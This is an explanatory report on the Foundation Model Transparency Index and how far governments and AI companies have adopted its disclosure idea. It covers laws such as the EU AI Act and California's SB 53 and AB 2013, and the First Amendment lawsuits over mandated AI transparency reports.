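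EleutherAI's critique also argued that the list suited commercial services better than research releases. The critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for BLOOMZ. For instance, Hugging Face could not know how many people the model affected, and monitoring them secretly would have been a breach of trust. The Index's researchers replied that a developer could earn the points on user data by stating that it did not store or sell any. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything they might be accused of.

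Later results partly support each side. StarCoder, another open collaboration, came first in 2024, so a research project could score very well once its developers answered each question explicitly. But several companies asked that year to mark some indicators as "not applicable", which the yes-or-no scoring did not allow.

The critics' broadest complaint was that the Index rewarded paperwork. They wrote that a gun manufacturer does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, and predicted a "pay-to-win game" in which large companies would hire staff to write documents that matched the checklist. The Index's researchers had already conceded much of this. In their example, a developer that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would score on wages, while one that paid $20 without disclosing it would not. They also admitted that they rounded up half-points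 and gave credit when a company explicitly said it does not share something. They argued that the score measures disclosure, not responsibility, and that people need the information before they can judge a company's conduct.

The prediction about large companies has not held up well. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta scored between 31 and 41, well behind the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. But effort does matter, since companies that year gained almost ten points on average after seeing their initial scores and amending their answers on about 19 indicators each.

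Some of the 2025 revisions moved toward what the critics wanted. Developers now had to publish the code and prompts for a test to score for making it reproducible. A new indicator covered how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, but no developer scored on it. Lambert was one of the outside reviewers of the new list of indicators. However, releasing a model's weights still earned one point, the same as publishing its terms of use.

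## Have companies and governments adopted the idea?

By February 2024, governments had written or were negotiating several policies that asked developers to disclose things about their models. Bommasani and colleagues checked six of them against the 100 indicators:

| Policy | Status in February 2024 | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mandatory, negotiated | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
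| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Mandatory, proposed | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canada's code of conduct | Voluntary | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order on AI | Mandatory, in effect | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Together the six policies covered 43 of the indicators. Twelve of those, including energy use and how long development took, appeared only in the AI Act. None of the policies covered the people who label training data. Five called for a description of the model's limitations, whereas the Index also calls for developers to demonstrate them.

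These counts are rough. The paper reports an average overlap of 10 indicators per policy, but the totals in its table average 13.8, with a median of 10.5. Only one person coded each policy, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. The voluntary codes were so general that it was hard to tell whether they matched a narrow indicator. A match also doesn't mean that the public would learn anything, since the executive order required companies to report only to the government.

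### What became of the six policies

Of the three mandatory policies, only the AI Act is in force. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the Foundation Model Transparency Act expired at the end of the session of Congress in which it was introduced. Members of both parties have since introduced a bill of the same name. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), the new bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for disclosing where training data comes from, how developers train their models and whether they collect users' data.

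The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Companies must give most of the documentation to regulators on request and to businesses that build on the model, and they must publish a summary of the training data. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for the documentation and encourages companies to consider making some of it public.

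Fifteen companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, promising to publish transparency reports on their safety tests and on their models' significant limitations and effects on fairness and bias. But the promise covered only future models. For the first seven signatories, these had to be more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and for the other eight, more powerful than the company's own best. Canada's code was a stopgap until Parliament passed an AI law, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

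The G7 code has come closest to producing regular public reports. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned the code into a questionnaire, and that April it published answers from the first 20 organisations. The questions cover how an organisation manages risk, so the answers describe the organisation more than any particular model.

### California's version

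California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a document that the law calls a "transparency report". It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the revoked executive order. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, every developer of such a model must publish:

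- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

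A company must publish the report when it releases a new model or a substantially changed version of an old one. If it offers the same model unchanged for two years, it need not publish a second report, even if the number of users has grown tenfold. Large developers must, however, review their safety frameworks every year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

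The law lets companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This resembles the proposal's rule on missing items but is somewhat stricter, because companies must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

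A second California law, AB 2013, covers much of what SB 53 leaves out about training data. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must publish a summary addressing twelve topics, all listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The summary can be very general. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) points out that an illustrator might learn which dataset to look in, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

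| | Who reports | On what | To whom | When | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | Any developer, voluntarily | 100 indicators | The public | Periodically, at no set interval | None required |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Uses, restrictions and catastrophic risk | The public; the state for internal use | At release; every three months for internal use | None required |
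| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI open to Californians | Training data | The public | At release | None required |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of general-purpose models | Design, training data and energy | Regulators and business customers; a data summary for the public | At release, then kept current | The European Commission can demand information and test models |
| OECD questionnaire | Organisations that volunteer | Risk management | The public | Yearly updates encouraged | None required |

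New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit would supply the verification that the proposal lacks. But an auditor checking how a company handles catastrophic risk would have no reason to look at data workers' wages or how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

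### What companies publish

SB 53 allows a company to put the required information in a model card or in a system card, a similar but usually longer document that major developers already published with new models. These developers can therefore comply with little change to their practices. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some companies' reporting was not consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public.

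Companies publish some figures regularly, mostly the kind that social media platforms report. OpenAI publishes half-yearly totals of government requests, and Anthropic also reports how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it receives.

In 2024, no developer scored on the Index's indicator for usage reports. The bigger change since then is that OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of what people use their chatbots for. In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for this kind of frequency estimate two years earlier. But OpenAI published it in an announcement about improvements to the chatbot, and a company that chooses when to release such figures can also stop releasing them.

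### How much is due to the proposal?

The six policies aren't evidence of the proposal's influence, because all of them were published or negotiated by the end of 2023, before the proposal appeared. The White House commitments and the G7 code already used the term "transparency reports", and Bommasani and colleagues presented their format as building on both. California could have taken the term from the commitments, the code or the proposal, or from social media companies' transparency reports.

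Rishi Bommasani himself provides a more direct link. He was a lead writer of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group set up by the governor published in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of that report, and the law's own findings praise the group's principles but don't mention the proposal. Bommasani probably helped persuade California that developers should have to disclose more, but the law shows little sign of his format. It requires nothing on training data, labour, energy or usage, and one of the few things it does require, the release date, is in the AI Act but not the Index.

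Bommasani was also a vice-chair of the group that drafted the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice. The code's form gives every company the same headings, as the proposal recommended. But negotiators had settled most of what companies must document before the proposal appeared, and Bommasani was one of hundreds of people who took part in the drafting.

### Can an American government require such reports?

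Requiring companies to publish transparency reports may raise a constitutional problem that voluntary reports do not, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Bommasani and colleagues noted this problem in 2024, and it has since become the main legal threat to disclosure laws in the United States.

Much depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, describe three. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets an intermediate test, *Central Hudson*, which requires that the government's interest be substantial and that the law directly advance it without going further than necessary. The easiest test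 to pass, *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Most laws survive it, but judges disagree about whether it applies outside cases of misleading advertising.

The first important case concerned AB 587, a California social media law. It required large platforms to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and harassment. They also had to report how many posts they flagged in each category, how often users viewed those posts and how many appeals they received. X sued. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision.

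Writing for the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) reasoned that a company's terms of service may be commercial speech but its opinions about them are different, and that defining hate speech means taking a position in a political argument. California replied that the law was only a transparency measure, and Smith answered, "transparency into what?" He applied strict scrutiny and found the law broader than necessary because a platform could, for example, disclose whether it moderated a category without defining it. California had not argued that the law could survive strict scrutiny.

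The state then conceded that the law violated the First Amendment, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). The final judgment, as summarised by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, permanently blocked the reporting on content categories, including the statistics, because they depended on the same six categories. Smith did not decide whether a state could require platforms to describe their enforcement in general terms.

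The ruling complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to have companies define categories of harmful output and count the outputs in each, by law if necessary. A law that listed "hate speech" or "misinformation" among the categories would closely resemble AB 587. A law about wrong answers to medical questions might fare better in court, since it would concern the quality of the company's own product. But deciding which answers are wrong can also be controversial.

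### The case about training data

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over AB 2013 as the law took effect. Its claims, as summarised in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), are that the law exposes trade secrets, compels speech and is too vague. xAI also argued that California wanted to influence what its models say by drawing attention to bias in their data.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He considered the required summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For instance, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data, and he saw nothing political in that. The remark about bias that xAI relied on came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and the law doesn't mention bias. He also didn't find the law too vague, because it lists what a summary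 must include.

But Bernal applied the intermediate test instead of the easier one, and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had presented more evidence. The company might show, for example, that general summaries are of little use to consumers.

xAI has a good argument on appeal, because Smith had rejected much of Bernal's reasoning in the earlier case. If information became commercial speech whenever it might affect a customer's choice, Smith wrote, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations. The best reply is that AB 2013 asks for facts about how a company made its product, while AB 587 asked for the company's views. California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*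 (2026) describes its brief on the state's side, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about products. By 28 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision.

### What the climate ruling suggests

On 9 November the Ninth Circuit ruled on two other California laws, which require large companies to report on climate change. Business groups had sued, and opponents complained of massive costs, as Stempel reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not require them to report other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers,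 or the financial risks of climate change.

This fits the advice Sokhansanj and Arnold had given legislators in June, to ask for facts about a product rather than judgments. Many of the proposal's indicators are such facts, including the size of the model, the hardware and the wages. Carbon emissions are a less clear case, because a developer with its own data centre would report its own emissions, while for one that rents computers from a cloud provider, emissions from the same training run would normally count as indirect.

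The risk summaries in SB 53 look more open to legal challenge than the rest of that law. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. California could argue that SB 53 is different because a developer summarises assessments made under its own framework, and because whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a more factual question than whether a post is harmful to a child. But the state wrote the definition of catastrophic risk, and a company might object to describing its product in those terms.
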